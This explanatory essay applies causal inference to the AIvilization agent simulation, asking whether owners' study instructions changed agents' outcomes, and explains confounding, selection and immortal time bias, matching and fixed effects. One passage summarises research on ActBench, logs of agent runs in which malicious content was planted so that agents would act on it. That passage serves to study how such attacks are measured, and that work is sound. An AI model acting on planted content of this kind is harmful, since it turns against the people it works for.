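# Did the prompt change the agents? Causal inference in simulated agent populations

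## The AIvilization case and the terms needed to judge it

Simulated agent populations are computer-run societies of software agents, each controlled by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The agents keep memories, make plans, work, trade and talk to one another, and the simulation logs what they do. Researchers use the logs to ask causal questions, such as whether a rule or a piece of advice changed how the agents fared. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with such questions, starts from the problem that two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the factor that nominally distinguishes them.

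AIvilization is a public simulation built in Hong Kong. In the first version of *AIvilization v0*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) examined agents that had reached high-status professions. The people directing these agents had often told them early on to study before working. One such goal began "Do not work yet; study until". Fan and colleagues did not conclude that this advice caused the agents' success. They wrote that favourable starting conditions could also explain the pattern, and that finding out would require controlled experiments, such as A/B tests that randomly assign the advice.

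### How an owner steers an agent

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology announced AIvilization on 19 August 2025 as a six-week experiment with 100,000 agents (HKUST, 2025). It launched publicly late that month. The population reached tens of thousands, and one analysis in a later version of the paper uses logs from 26,434 agents. Each agent has an owner, the human who created it, gave it a personality type and can keep sending it messages.

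Those messages travel by three routes. One is a long-term goal, which the owner sets and the platform writes into the agent's long-term memory. The agent's planner splits the goal into parallel branches, such as personal development, production and trading, and breaks each branch into smaller tasks. In every planning cycle, it picks the task that best fits the goal and the agent's present state. The planner redoes the top-level split only after a major change of circumstances, so a goal set on the first day can keep shaping choices for many cycles without further input from the owner. The goal cannot override the rules, so an agent told to study still needs the energy, time and means to do it.

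The second route is the short command, which interrupts whatever the agent is doing and uses up a ticket, according to *Temporary Prompt*, a page of Aivilization's official player guide. The third route is ordinary chat. According to the same page, the agent also records information from conversations in long-term memory, so an owner who never sets a goal about studying may still have persuaded the agent in chat to study.

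Below, "instruction" means a long-term goal of the first kind, such as "study before you work". An agent's "exposure" is whether, when, and how often it received the instruction.

### What studying costs

The platform's rules tie good jobs to education, but they also require agents to spend time and resources on it, so the answer is not obvious. Aivilization's *Learning System*, another page of the guide, lists three ways to gain one point of education. Paid learning takes one hour of game time and 200 coins. Reading takes an hour and uses up a book. Self-study costs no coins but takes three hours and three times the energy. An agent earns nothing while it studies, and it still has to eat.

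In the default settings that Fan and colleagues published, a cleaner needs no education and has a base wage of 250. A teacher needs at least 176 points and has a base wage of 380, while a chief executive needs at least 604 points and has a base wage of 1,411. The actual requirements can be higher because they also depend on how educated the other agents are. Earning 176 points by self-study takes 528 game hours, or 22 days without sleep, and leads to a base wage about 50% above the cleaner's. Most of the wage increase comes in the very top jobs. Aivilization's *Career System*, the guide's page on jobs, gives a much steeper scale, from 270 for a cleaner to 8,570 for a chief executive, so the reward for long study depends a good deal on which figures were in force.

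Education alone does not get an agent hired. The better jobs also require better housing and, from the second tier up, possession of a particular good, which for the top tier is a circuit board. An agent that stays out of work to study gives up wages that could have gone towards both. It can still make and sell goods, since the platform treats production and employment as separate activities, and education raises its productive efficiency as well as its job prospects. Telling an agent to study first could therefore help it, do nothing, or leave it well educated but too poor to qualify for the better jobs. The outcome depends on how agents behave under these rules, so one has to measure it.

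### One agent, two outcomes

With its announcement, HKUST reported that a character created by Chen Xingyan, a student on the research team, had become the "richest man" on the game's wealth ranking under her "patient guidance". This raises the question of whether her guidance caused the character's success.

To answer, one would need two numbers. Write *Y*(1) for the character's wealth on a given day if it receives the guidance, and *Y*(0) for its wealth on the same day if it does not. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of the guidance on this one character is the difference, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Now let *D* be 1 if the character in fact received the guidance and 0 if it did not. What the platform logs is

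*Y* = *D* · *Y*(1) + (1 − *D*) · *Y*(0).

For Chen's character, *D* is 1, so the second term drops out and the log contains *Y*(1). Even a more detailed log would not contain *Y*(0), because the character's unguided life never happened. The character might have grown rich without guidance. Another character that received no guidance is a poor substitute, since it had a different personality, owner and luck in the market.

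With many agents, the target becomes the average effect, which is the mean of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over all of them. Nobody has observed these differences, but we can still estimate their mean. A small invented example shows how to do this and how it can go wrong. Its wages are base wages from the platform's default settings.

| Agent | Job and wage without the instruction, *Y*(0) | Job and wage with it, *Y*(1) | Effect |
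|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cleaner, 250 | Stock clerk, 260 | +10 |
| B | Stock clerk, 260 | Cleaner, 250 | −10 |
| C | Chef, 356 | Teacher, 380 | +24 |
| D | Nurse, 366 | Nurse, 366 | 0 |

The average effect is 6. The advice leaves Agent B worse off, for example because the agent never earned enough for the housing a stock clerk needs.

Suppose the owners of C and D are the attentive ones. They give the instruction and also look after housing and job applications, so their agents do well with or without the instruction. In the log, C then earns 380 and D earns 366 with the instruction, and A earns 250 and B earns 260 without it. The instructed agents earn 118 more on average, about twenty times the true average effect.

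### Selection, confounders and chance

The 118 has two parts. The instruction raised the wages of C and D by 12 on average. The other 106 is the gap that would have separated C and D from A and B with no instruction at all. In general, with E for an average and the bar for "among agents with",

E[*Y* | *D* = 1] − E[*Y* | *D* = 0] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *D* = 1] + { E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 0] }.

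The left side can be computed from a log. The first term on the right is the average effect of the instruction on the agents that received it. The term in braces is the difference in how the two groups would have fared without the instruction. "Selection" is any process that makes the compared agents differ for reasons other than the instruction. A common source of selection is a confounder, which influences both which agents receive the instruction and how they fare. In the example, the confounder is the owner's attentiveness.

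By that definition, the favourable start in the February paper's caveat confounds the comparison only if it both helps the agent and makes the instruction more likely. The second condition is plausible, since an owner can more easily tell an agent not to work yet when the agent has something to live on.

Random assignment removes the term in braces, on average. If a coin toss decides *D*, then *D* is unrelated to anything about the agent, including both of its potential outcomes, and so

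E[*Y* | *D* = 1] = E[*Y*(1) | *D* = 1] = E[*Y*(1)]

E[*Y* | *D* = 0] = E[*Y*(0) | *D* = 0] = E[*Y*(0)].

In each line, the first equality only restates what the log records for that group. The second holds because a coin flip assigned the agents, and a group picked by chance has, on average, the same potential outcomes as the whole population. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the average effect, without anyone having to list or measure the confounders.

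In the example there are six ways to pick two agents out of four. If the random draw gives the instruction to A and B, the difference in mean wages is −106. Picking A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D gives 7, 5, 7 and 5 respectively, and picking C and D gives 118 again. The estimate is called unbiased because the mean of these six differences is 6, exactly the average effect. A single draw can still be far from the average effect, as the first and last are. This is a serious problem with four agents, but with several thousand a badly lopsided draw is very unlikely, and the size of the remaining error can be calculated. The argument assumes that instructing one agent doesn't affect the others' wages, and the platform's education quotas make that assumption doubtful.

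### From the claim to a question

The claim "Early advice to study leads to success" is too vague to test, but an experiment could test a more specific version, such as this one. On its first game day, each character created in a given week would have one of two messages written into its long-term memory. One would be "Do not take a job until your education score reaches 110; study first." The other would be a neutral message of similar length, in the same place, without the advice. The question would be whether the advice raises the average base wage of the job held just after the twelfth weekly hiring round, with unemployed characters counted as zero.

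Each part of this closes a gap in the original claim. "All characters" is needed because the February observation starts from agents that succeeded and works back to what their owners had told them. A high share of instructed agents among the successful means little without the share among everyone else. The analysis has to start from all the agents at the time of the instruction and follow them forward, including those that fail.

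The wording has to be exact because the planner works from the text. "Study before you work" has no stopping point, so an agent could follow it by studying for an afternoon or for a year. The score of 110 points, at which the platform grants university level, is one of several possible choices. The experiment would measure the effect of *telling* an agent to study, which differs from the effect of studying because some agents will ignore the goal and others would have studied anyway.

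Because of this last possibility, the alternative must be specified as carefully as the instruction. An agent without the owner's instruction can still have a goal, either from the platform's initial set-up or from its own reflection, and it may still pursue education. In a controlled experiment in the later version of the paper, Fan and colleagues gave 80 agents a goal about high-technology production, income and staying in good physical condition. With the full planner, these agents raised their education scores from zero to an average of 20.9, compared with 6.4 and 4.1 with two simplified planners. The effect of the advice therefore depends on what the agents would have done without it, which can change several-fold with the planner.

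The education score would be a poor outcome measure on its own, because a rise would mainly show that the agents followed the instruction. Wealth is closer to what owners care about, but a few very rich agents can dominate the average. The original claim was about the job an agent holds, and a comparison of jobs should include unemployed agents. Fan and colleagues restricted their analysis of education and wealth to 11,856 employed characters, which makes sense for a study of what jobs pay. Here, however, an instruction not to work yet leaves some agents unemployed, and excluding them would hide part of its harm.

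The result can depend on the date when outcomes are measured. Reaching 110 points takes at least 110 game hours with paid lessons or books, and 330 hours, almost two weeks without sleep, by self-study. According to Aivilization's guide, hiring runs in weekly cycles, with applications judged at midnight on the fourth day. An agent that follows the instruction and relies on self-study therefore misses the first rounds, so a comparison after one week would almost inevitably make the instruction look harmful. Twelve rounds leave time for any benefit of studying to appear. The experimenters should fix the date before they see the results, so that they can't pick the week that makes the instruction look best.

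Fan and colleagues already have much of the setup needed to test whether the advice to study changed the agents. Their planner experiment started every agent with health, satiety and energy at 60 and with no money, education or possessions. It also gave each planner the same mix of personalities, with five agents of each of sixteen types. This rules out favourable starting conditions as an explanation for differences between planners. But the experiment varied the planner and gave all the agents in a given task the same goal, so no group went without the advice to study.

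## Why instructed agents can do better when the instruction does nothing

Suppose there are 1,000 agents. Half have engaged owners, who log in most days, and half have casual owners. Among engaged owners, 80% send the instruction to study before working, compared with 20% of casual owners. The instruction has no effect in this example. Agents with engaged owners get a high-status job 40% of the time and agents with casual owners 10% of the time, whether or not they received the instruction.

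| Owner | Instruction | Agents | High-status jobs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Sent | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Engaged | Not sent | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Casual | Sent | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Casual | Not sent | 400 | 40 | 10% |

An analyst who cannot tell engaged owners from casual ones can only compare all the instructed agents with all the uninstructed ones. Of the 500 instructed agents, 170 (34%) have a high-status job, compared with 80 (16%) of the 500 uninstructed agents. This gap of 18 percentage points disappears when we compare agents with the same kind of owner.

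Eighty percent of the instructed agents have engaged owners, compared with 20% of the uninstructed ones, a difference of 60 points. Having an engaged owner raises the success rate by 30 points, so the instructed agents' success rate is 18 points higher (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). There would be no gap if engaged owners were equally common in both groups or had no effect on success.

Collecting more agents would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of something other than the instruction's effect. With 500 agents in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 23 points. With 50,000 in each, it would run from about 17.5 to 18.5.

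A well-known example from medicine is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, in which 2,787 men received a placebo. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, recall that men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than men who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the men who took them reliably were probably healthier or looked after themselves better. Most of the gap disappeared when Murray and Hernán took detailed health records into account, which fits this explanation. Likewise, owners who send their agents a study goal may be more careful than owners who don't.

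### Looking back from the successes

The 1,000 agents also yield two percentages that are easy to confuse. Of the 250 agents with a high-status job, 170 (68%) had received the instruction. Those 170 were 34% of the 500 agents that received the instruction. The AIvilization observation is like the 68% because it describes the agents that succeeded, not the success rate of instructed agents.

The 68% alone is compatible with any relation between instruction and success, because it is calculated from only the 250 successful agents. It would be the same however many of the 750 unsuccessful agents had received the instruction.

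| Unsuccessful agents that had the instruction | Success rate with the instruction | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the example above) | 34% | 16% |
| 68% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% |

If nearly every player opens with a study goal, perhaps because a popular guide recommends it, then finding that goal behind only 68% of the successes would be evidence against it, because the goal would be less common among successes than among players overall. An analyst who also knows the rate of exposure among the failures can show an association, but the top row has such an association in a population where the instruction has no effect.

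Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, encountered this problem in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 logs from real agent runs in which someone had planted malicious content for the agent to find. In 84.9% of the runs where the attack worked, the content had reached the agent through a service's response rather than another route, such as a local file. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to service responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 means no difference, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data supported no conclusion about which route was more dangerous.

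Political scientists call the underlying mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome of interest. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and each time her conclusions differed from the original ones.

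### Advantages that came before the advice

Engaged owners are only one possible source of a misleading gap. A causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, helps to keep track of the others. The claim under test is an arrow from the instruction to the high-status job, perhaps passing through hours of study and the education score. In the 1,000-agent example that arrow is missing, and the diagram is just

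instruction ← owner's engagement → high-status job.

The instruction and the job are still correlated because they share a cause. Anything else that affects both can produce the same correlation.

One possible explanation is the agent's situation when the owner writes the goal. Fan and colleagues report that new agents start with the same energy, satiety and health by default, so differences on the first day may be modest. But an owner can write the goal days later, when some agents have savings and others do not, and may consider the agent's savings when writing it.

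Agents also enter the world on different dates, and early entry has advantages. The education requirement for a job can rise as other agents study, and the circuit board needed for the top tier became almost ten times as expensive over the period covered by the platform's market records. If the keenest players joined first and also wrote more study goals, those goals would be correlated with better jobs even if studying had no effect.

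Either advantage should be visible in records from before the instruction. The instructed agents would already have had more money or better housing, or would have registered earlier. The gap in outcomes would then be smaller between instructed and uninstructed agents that registered in the same week and had similar balances when the instruction went out.

### Advice that follows success

Owners can also react to how their agents are doing. An owner whose agent is climbing the wealth ranking has a reason to come back and set it a long-term goal, while one whose agent is stagnating may stop playing. The agent's success then causes the instruction, which is called reverse causation.

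The diagram can represent this without an arrow that runs backwards in time if it treats progress at different dates as separate factors. Progress in week two has one arrow to the instruction in week three and another to the job in week twelve, so it is a common cause, as the owner's engagement was. In the log, the instructed agents would start to pull ahead before the instruction arrived, and their progress would not speed up afterwards.

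Under these conditions, even harmful advice can appear to help. Suppose owners advise only agents that have a 90% chance of getting a high-status job, and the interruption lowers that chance to 80%. If the agents without advice have a 20% chance, the log will show advised agents ahead by about 60 percentage points, even though the advice lowered their chance by 10 points.

An experiment in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) makes such harm plausible. The researchers replayed recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents carry out tasks. They stopped each replay at a random step, inserted a message meant to steer the agent, and let it finish. Runs that had originally succeeded scored lower on average with every steering method they tried. However, those runs already had full marks, so their scores could only stay level or fall, and an agent whose choices involve chance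 may fail a second attempt even without a message. The result is a reason to take seriously the risk of interrupting an agent that is doing well, but it does not measure the average effect of advice.

### Lasting long enough to receive advice

An owner who has abandoned the game sends no instructions. Suppose 1,000 new agents register, and 400 of them fall idle within a month and never get a high-status job. In week five, the owners of the other 600 agents each toss a coin to decide whether to send the study goal, and exactly half send it. The goal has no effect, and 30% of the active agents get a high-status job whether or not they receive it.

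An analyst sorts all 1,000 agents by whether they ever received the goal. Of the 300 that did, 90 succeeded, or 30%. Of the 700 that did not, 90 succeeded, or 13%. The 17-point gap comes entirely from counting the 400 agents that dropped out as uninstructed. It appears even though the owners who were still playing decided by coin toss whether to give the goal.

Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The "immortal" time is the period between registration and the message. No member of the instructed group can drop out during it, because an agent that did would never have joined the group. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, illustrate the bias by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens life. A scientist must live until the award to count as a winner, but a colleague who published similar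 work at the same time can die the day after publication and still count as a non-winner. Survival up to the award is therefore a confounder.

The bias has affected research on real treatments. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* examines a study of 22,620 patients in Ontario, aged over 65, who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The study counted patients as users of an inhaled steroid if they filled a prescription in the first 90 days, and found a 29% lower death rate among users. A patient who died in the first week without visiting a pharmacy counted as a non-user, so some of the apparent benefit came from the definition of a user.

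An agent log shows signs of this problem when no instructed agent drops out before its message date and failures among the uninstructed agents are concentrated in the first weeks. Yang and colleagues point out that just starting the clock later for the instructed agents does not solve the problem. In the example, the success rates would still be 30% and 13%, because the dropouts would still be in the uninstructed group.

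Comparing only the 600 agents still active in week five solves the problem here, giving 30% on each side. This works because the owners flipped coins and nobody had sent the goal before that week. If the goal had gone out on the first day, an order not to work might have left some agents penniless and led their owners to give up. The comparison would then leave out the agents that the instruction had harmed. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about the landmark method, which sorts patients by the treatment they received before a fixed date and excludes everyone who died before it.

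### Advice that arrives with other help

An owner who writes a study goal usually does other things on the same visit, such as commanding the agent to buy food or sell goods, or talking to it about which job to seek. A timely command to buy a missing circuit board could matter more than the study goal. In the diagram, the owner's visit has arrows to the goal, the commands and the chat, and each of these may have its own arrow to the job. Comparing agents with and without the goal therefore measures the combined effect of all three.

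Lewis, Rao and Reiley describe a similar pattern in online advertising, which they call activity bias. People who are busy online on a given day see more advertisements that day and also do more of everything else. In one of their experiments, many more people signed up at a competitor's website on the day they saw a company's advertisement than on other days, though the advertisement had minimal effect on those sign-ups. Similarly, an AIvilization owner could set a study goal, give several commands and have a long chat all on the same busy day.

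If this is the explanation, goals, commands and chat messages will cluster on the same days in the log. Agents that received many commands but no study goal will do about as well as agents that received both. The instructed agents may also do better at things that advice to study should not affect, such as eating before their satiety runs low. Similarly, *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who reliably took their placebo had better outcomes for motor-vehicle and workplace accidents, which a pill with no drug in it is unlikely to prevent.

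Bundling can also make it unclear which agents count as instructed. According to Fan and colleagues, the platform records the result of each command in the agent's short-term memory, and relevant experiences can later pass into long-term memory, where they may change its habits. An agent whose owner repeatedly commands it to study could therefore acquire a studying habit without receiving a study goal. The analyst would put it in the uninstructed group, which would understate the difference between the two groups if studying helps.

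### When selection hides a real benefit

Owners may also give advice mainly to agents in trouble. Suppose 500 agents are struggling and 500 are thriving, and the instruction now works. It raises a struggling agent's chance of a high-status job from 10% to 20%, and a thriving agent's from 40% to 50%. Owners send the instruction to 80% of the struggling agents and 20% of the thriving ones.

In the instructed group, 80 of the 400 struggling agents and 50 of the 100 thriving agents then succeed, for a total of 130 out of 500, or 26%. In the uninstructed group, 10 of the 100 struggling agents and 160 of the 400 thriving agents succeed, for a total of 170 out of 500, or 34%. The instruction therefore appears to lower the success rate by 8 points, even though it helps every agent that receives it.

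Logs of coding agents show a similar reversal, involving the length of a run rather than an instruction. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, for two widely used agents on two sets of programming tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found that runs get longer as tasks get harder, for all 19 agents examined. Among runs on the same task, however, the successful ones were longer than the failed ones.

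The comparison within tasks also does not settle whether letting an agent run longer would help it. It compares different agents, and Mehtiyev and Assunção note that the length of a run also reflects how capable the agent is. Capability can therefore confound the result even when the task is held fixed.

Nobody has established whether owners in AIvilization mostly advise the agents that are doing well or the ones that are doing badly. The raw gap between instructed and uninstructed agents could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the instruction.

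### The objection that everything is logged

A simulation can store every balance, purchase, message and memory with the time at which it changed, whereas a hospital database lacks most of what matters about a patient's life. With the simulation's full record, it seems an analyst could compare agents that were alike in every respect except the instruction, so one might argue that hidden confounders are a problem for studies of people but not of software.

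The reply would be quite persuasive if a program assigned the instructions by a known rule. The log would contain everything the rule depended on, and the analyst could compare agents in the same recorded state, as long as the rule gave the instruction to some of them and not to others. The reply would also be somewhat persuasive for goals that an agent sets through its own reflection. Apart from the random draw by which the language model picks its words, everything that shaped such a goal was in the model's input, which the platform can save. In practice, however, two agents with months of separate memories almost never give the model the same input.

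On AIvilization, however, the instructions come from people outside the simulation. The platform can record what an owner typed, but not why. One owner may write "study first" after reading a strategy guide and planning for housing and job applications, while another may write the same words on a whim. Their agents' prospects can be very different even if their records are identical on the day of the message.

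Attention is even harder to recover, because much of it leaves no message. An owner's readiness to step in can determine whether a bad week ruins an agent, but an owner who checks every evening and finds nothing to correct may leave the same messages in the log as one who has forgotten the agent exists. Login times, if the platform keeps them, would help tell these owners apart, but would not show what an owner would have done if the agent had run out of food.

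Logs can also record some kinds of exposure better than others. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to find when each agent first encountered the malicious content, they succeeded in 96.65% of cases for content in service responses but in only 69.31% for content from local files, memory and similar sources. An analyst of AIvilization could face the same imbalance. Searching for the wording of a study goal would easily find one entered as a long-term goal, but could miss the influence of an owner who talked an agent into studying over a dozen chats.

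## Correcting the logs statistically, and how such corrections have fared

The platform records each agent's savings, housing, education score and registration date, so an analyst can compare instructed agents with uninstructed agents that started from a similar position. This can be fairer than comparing all instructed agents with all uninstructed ones, but how close the result comes to the true effect depends on what the log omits.

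### Comparing agents that started alike

The matching method pairs each instructed agent with one or more uninstructed agents that had the same recorded characteristics just before the instruction arrived. In the invented log below, 400 agents received the study instruction and 600 did not.

| Savings before the instruction | Instructed agents | Success rate | Uninstructed agents | Success rate |
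|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 50% | 100 | 45% |
| Low | 100 | 20% | 500 | 15% |

Overall, 42.5% of the instructed agents succeeded, compared with 20% of the uninstructed ones, a gap of 22.5 points. Among agents with similar savings, the gap is 5 points. The remaining 17.5 points arise because three quarters of the instructed agents had high savings, compared with one sixth of the uninstructed ones. If the gap differed between the two rows, the analyst would weight each row's gap by its number of instructed agents to get the average effect on instructed agents.

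When dozens of characteristics are recorded, few agents have an exact match. Analysts therefore often match on the propensity score, the estimated probability, based on the records, that an agent with given characteristics would receive the instruction. Two agents with the same score may differ in savings or housing, but over many such agents these differences balance out between those who received the instruction and those who didn't.

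Regression does a similar job with an equation, such as

*Y* = α + β*D* + γ₁*X*₁ + γ₂*X*₂ + … + ε,

where *D* is 1 for instructed agents, the *X*s are recorded characteristics and ε is everything else. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of the instruction on agents with equal *X*s. Regression uses the data more fully than matching but can hide a lack of comparable agents. If every rich agent had received the instruction, matching would find no partners for them, while regression would extend the trend from poorer agents and still produce a number.

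Both methods need the same assumption, which statisticians call unconfoundedness, or no unmeasured confounder:

(*Y*(0), *Y*(1)) ⊥ *D* | *X*.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption is that, among agents with the same records *X*, the instructed ones are as promising as the rest. In the 1,000-agent example, matching on the type of owner would satisfy this, but matching on savings alone probably would not. The log cannot confirm the assumption, because it never contains both potential outcomes for any agent.

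The analyst must also use only *X*s measured before the instruction, such as savings on the day before. The instruction could help by raising the education score, so holding constant the score from a month later would remove that benefit from the estimate.

In the revised version of the AIvilization paper, Fan and colleagues regressed employed agents' net worth on their education scores. Each extra point was associated with about 0.45% more wealth, so an agent with 110 points is predicted to be about 64% richer than one with none. The regression includes education and its square but doesn't adjust for registration date, earlier savings or differences between owners. Rich agents can also afford more paid lessons, so some of the association may run from wealth to education. Fan and colleagues present the result as a description of inequality on the platform. Using the 64% to predict the effect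 of advising agents to study would require much stronger assumptions.

### How adjusted estimates compare with trials

Researchers can test these corrections directly in online advertising, where companies have run many randomised trials of advertisements that also produced ordinary logs. Activity bias affects those logs much as owners' engagement affects the AIvilization logs.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 Facebook advertising trials in the United States, with a median of about 7.4 million users per trial. Each trial randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the advertisement, or a control group, which could not. In the median trial, 77% of the test group saw the advertisement. Whether a user saw it depended on how often they visited Facebook and which advertisers won the automated auctions for ad space.

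The trial gives the true effect, apart from random error. The researchers compared the whole test group with the whole control group and scaled up the difference to allow for users in the test group who never saw the advertisement. They then ignored the control group, as if there had been no trial, and tried to recover the same effect by comparing users in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who did not.

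They had over 5,000 characteristics of each user for this, including age, interests, recent activity and past dealings with the advertiser. They also had Facebook's forecast of how likely the user was to respond, which Facebook uses partly to decide who sees an advertisement. They tried matching on the propensity score, with users sorted into 100 bands, and double machine learning. Double machine learning uses flexible models to predict both who sees the advertisement and who buys. It fits the models on one part of the data, applies them to another, and estimates the effect from what the predictions leave unexplained.

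The table gives the median "lift", the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of an action among the people who saw it.

| Action | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The median estimate from double machine learning was about three to five times the median from the trials, and the median estimate from matching was six to thirteen times as large as the trials' median. Many trials measured several actions, so there were 1,673 comparisons. The estimates from matching differed from the trial results by more than chance would explain in 89% of these comparisons, and those from double machine learning did so in 75%.

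Gordon and colleagues chose the trials to represent large experiments on Facebook, so this failure was not isolated to unusual campaigns. An earlier study of 15 trials there had prompted their work. The corrections did better for campaigns aimed at a broad public than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when more of the test group had not seen the advertisement, which left more people to compare with. Such people were extremely scarce in the 2011 study of activity bias by Lewis, Rao and Reiley. Its advertisement reached 95% of American traffic, so the non-experimental comparison had to use people in other countries.

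Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to missing data rather than to the choice of model. Facebook decides whether to show an advertisement at a particular moment, using information that it typically does not keep for later analysis. AIvilization owners also decide whether to write to their agents at particular moments, after looking at them. To reconstruct those decisions, the platform would have to record every visit, what the owner saw, and whether the owner then wrote anything. Visits without a message could then serve as comparisons.

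The errors may differ in size for simulated agents. An advertisement usually has a small effect, so even a modest hidden difference between viewers and non-viewers can exceed it. A study instruction might have a large effect, in which case the same difference would matter less. But Facebook knew far more about its users than researchers can usually learn about an agent's owner from its log, so there is little reason to expect matching on agents' records to work better.

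### Comparing an agent with itself

An analyst can remove some unrecorded differences between owners by comparing each agent only with itself at other times. Fan and colleagues do this in the revised paper, which omits the earlier observation about early advice to study. They instead examine whether an agent's description of itself changes more when its owner has been sending messages.

Each agent has a portrait, a text with fields for belief, mood, values, habits, personality and diary, which the language model revises after meaningful experiences. Fan and colleagues turned each version into a list of numbers based on how often short sequences of two or three characters occur in it, with more weight on sequences that are rare in the agent's other portraits. The distance between two consecutive versions is 0 if they have the same mix of sequences and 1 if they have none in common. They then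 fitted the model

*d*ₐₜ = αₐ + λ(day) + β*z*ₐₜ + γ*x*ₐₜ + εₐₜ.

Here *d* is the distance for agent *a* over interval *t*, which is the time between two versions of the agent's portrait. The term *z* describes the messages its owner sent in that interval. The controls in *x* are the length of the interval, in game time and in real time, and its place in the agent's history. The fixed effects are separate constants for each agent (α) and each game day (λ).

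The portrait analyses use the 13,173 agents with at least eight versions, which supply 484,823 intervals. Consecutive portraits have an average similarity of 0.238, so their average distance is about 0.76. The last column of the table gives each estimate as a share of that average distance.

| Messages in the interval | Extra distance | 95% interval | Share of average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
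| Any | 0.0030 | 0.0011 to 0.0048 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 to 0.0049 | 0.3% |
| 2–3 | 0.0011 | −0.0010 to 0.0032 | 0.1% |
| 4–7 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 to 0.0059 | 0.5% |
| 8 or more | 0.0084 | 0.0043 to 0.0125 | 1.1% |

Fan and colleagues compared intervals in which the owner sent messages with intervals in which the owner sent none. After correcting for testing several categories, they still found evidence of a difference for four to seven messages and for eight or more, but not for fewer.

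Fan and colleagues also estimated the three message routes separately. The coefficient was 0.0022 for daily prompts, 0.0012 for commands and 0.0026 for chat, and only the daily-prompt coefficient remained statistically significant after the same kind of correction. They see this as consistent with a design in which goals affect the agent more deeply than commands or chat do. However, the chat estimate is larger than the prompt estimate, though less precise, so these figures don't show that prompts matter more.

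None of this measures success. The distance has no direction, so an agent that becomes keener on studying can score the same as one that gives it up. The portrait also includes a diary, so an agent that records an unusual conversation with its owner will have a different portrait even if its values and habits don't change.

### What fixed effects remove

Suppose agent P's portrait always changes by a distance of 0.80 per interval and agent Q's by 0.70, whatever their owners do. P's owner writes in eight intervals out of ten and Q's in two out of ten. Pooling the intervals gives an average distance of 0.78 with messages and 0.72 without, a gap of 0.06 even though the messages have no effect. The agent constants in the model in effect subtract each agent's own average from its distances, which sets every interval to zero and removes the gap.

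The same subtraction removes any other constant trait of an agent or its owner, such as the agent's initial personality type or the owner's general diligence, even if nobody recorded it. The day constants remove shocks that affect all agents equally on a given game day, such as a general rise in prices. Removing unrecorded influences is an advantage over matching, which can only use what is in the records.

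Events that affect one agent at one time remain. An agent might lose its job, which changes its mood and diary and also brings its owner back to give advice. The diagram for that interval is

message ← job loss → change in portrait.

Subtracting the agent's constant does not help, because it is the same before and after the job loss. An owner's attention can also vary, for instance when a holiday leaves the owner more time both for messages and for conversations about the agent's plans.

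Even modest events of this kind could produce the published estimate. Suppose they add 0.03 to the distance, about 4% of its average, and occur in 25% of intervals with messages but 15% of those without. Messages would then appear to add 0.003 (0.03 × 0.10) even if they had no effect. To account for the 0.0084 estimated for intervals with eight or more messages, events of the same size would have to be 28 percentage points more common in those intervals. Owners may well write that much mainly when something important has happened, so this larger estimate is weak evidence that the messages are the cause.

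Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, explain why small effects are so vulnerable. With two equally large groups, the share of the variation in an outcome that the exposure explains is

*R*² = ¼ (Δ/σ)²,

where Δ is the difference between the groups' averages and σ is the standard deviation within them. Their example is a successful campaign that raises average spending by $0.35 when the standard deviation is $75, which gives an *R*² of 0.0000054. A hidden factor that explained just 0.01% of the variation in spending would outweigh the advertisement by a factor of more than ten.

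If portrait distances had a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.0030 between two groups of equal size would explain about 0.02% of their variation. Nearly half a million intervals are enough to detect such a difference, but not to rule out a hidden factor with an effect of the same size.

Only about half the agents have the eight portraits needed for inclusion. If messages help some agents last long enough to qualify, or drive some owners away, then the messages helped determine which agents were analyzed. An agent whose owner wrote in every interval, or in none, provides no comparison between intervals with and without messages, so the estimates mostly describe agents whose owners wrote in some intervals but not others.

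### When results influence later messages

Owners also respond to what has already happened to their agents. Political scientists Kosuke Imai and In Song Kim have shown that the usual causal reading of a model with unit constants requires that past outcomes not influence current treatment and that past treatments not directly influence current outcomes. Both conditions are doubtful here, since an owner may write because last week's portrait was disappointing, and last week's goal may still be changing the portrait today.

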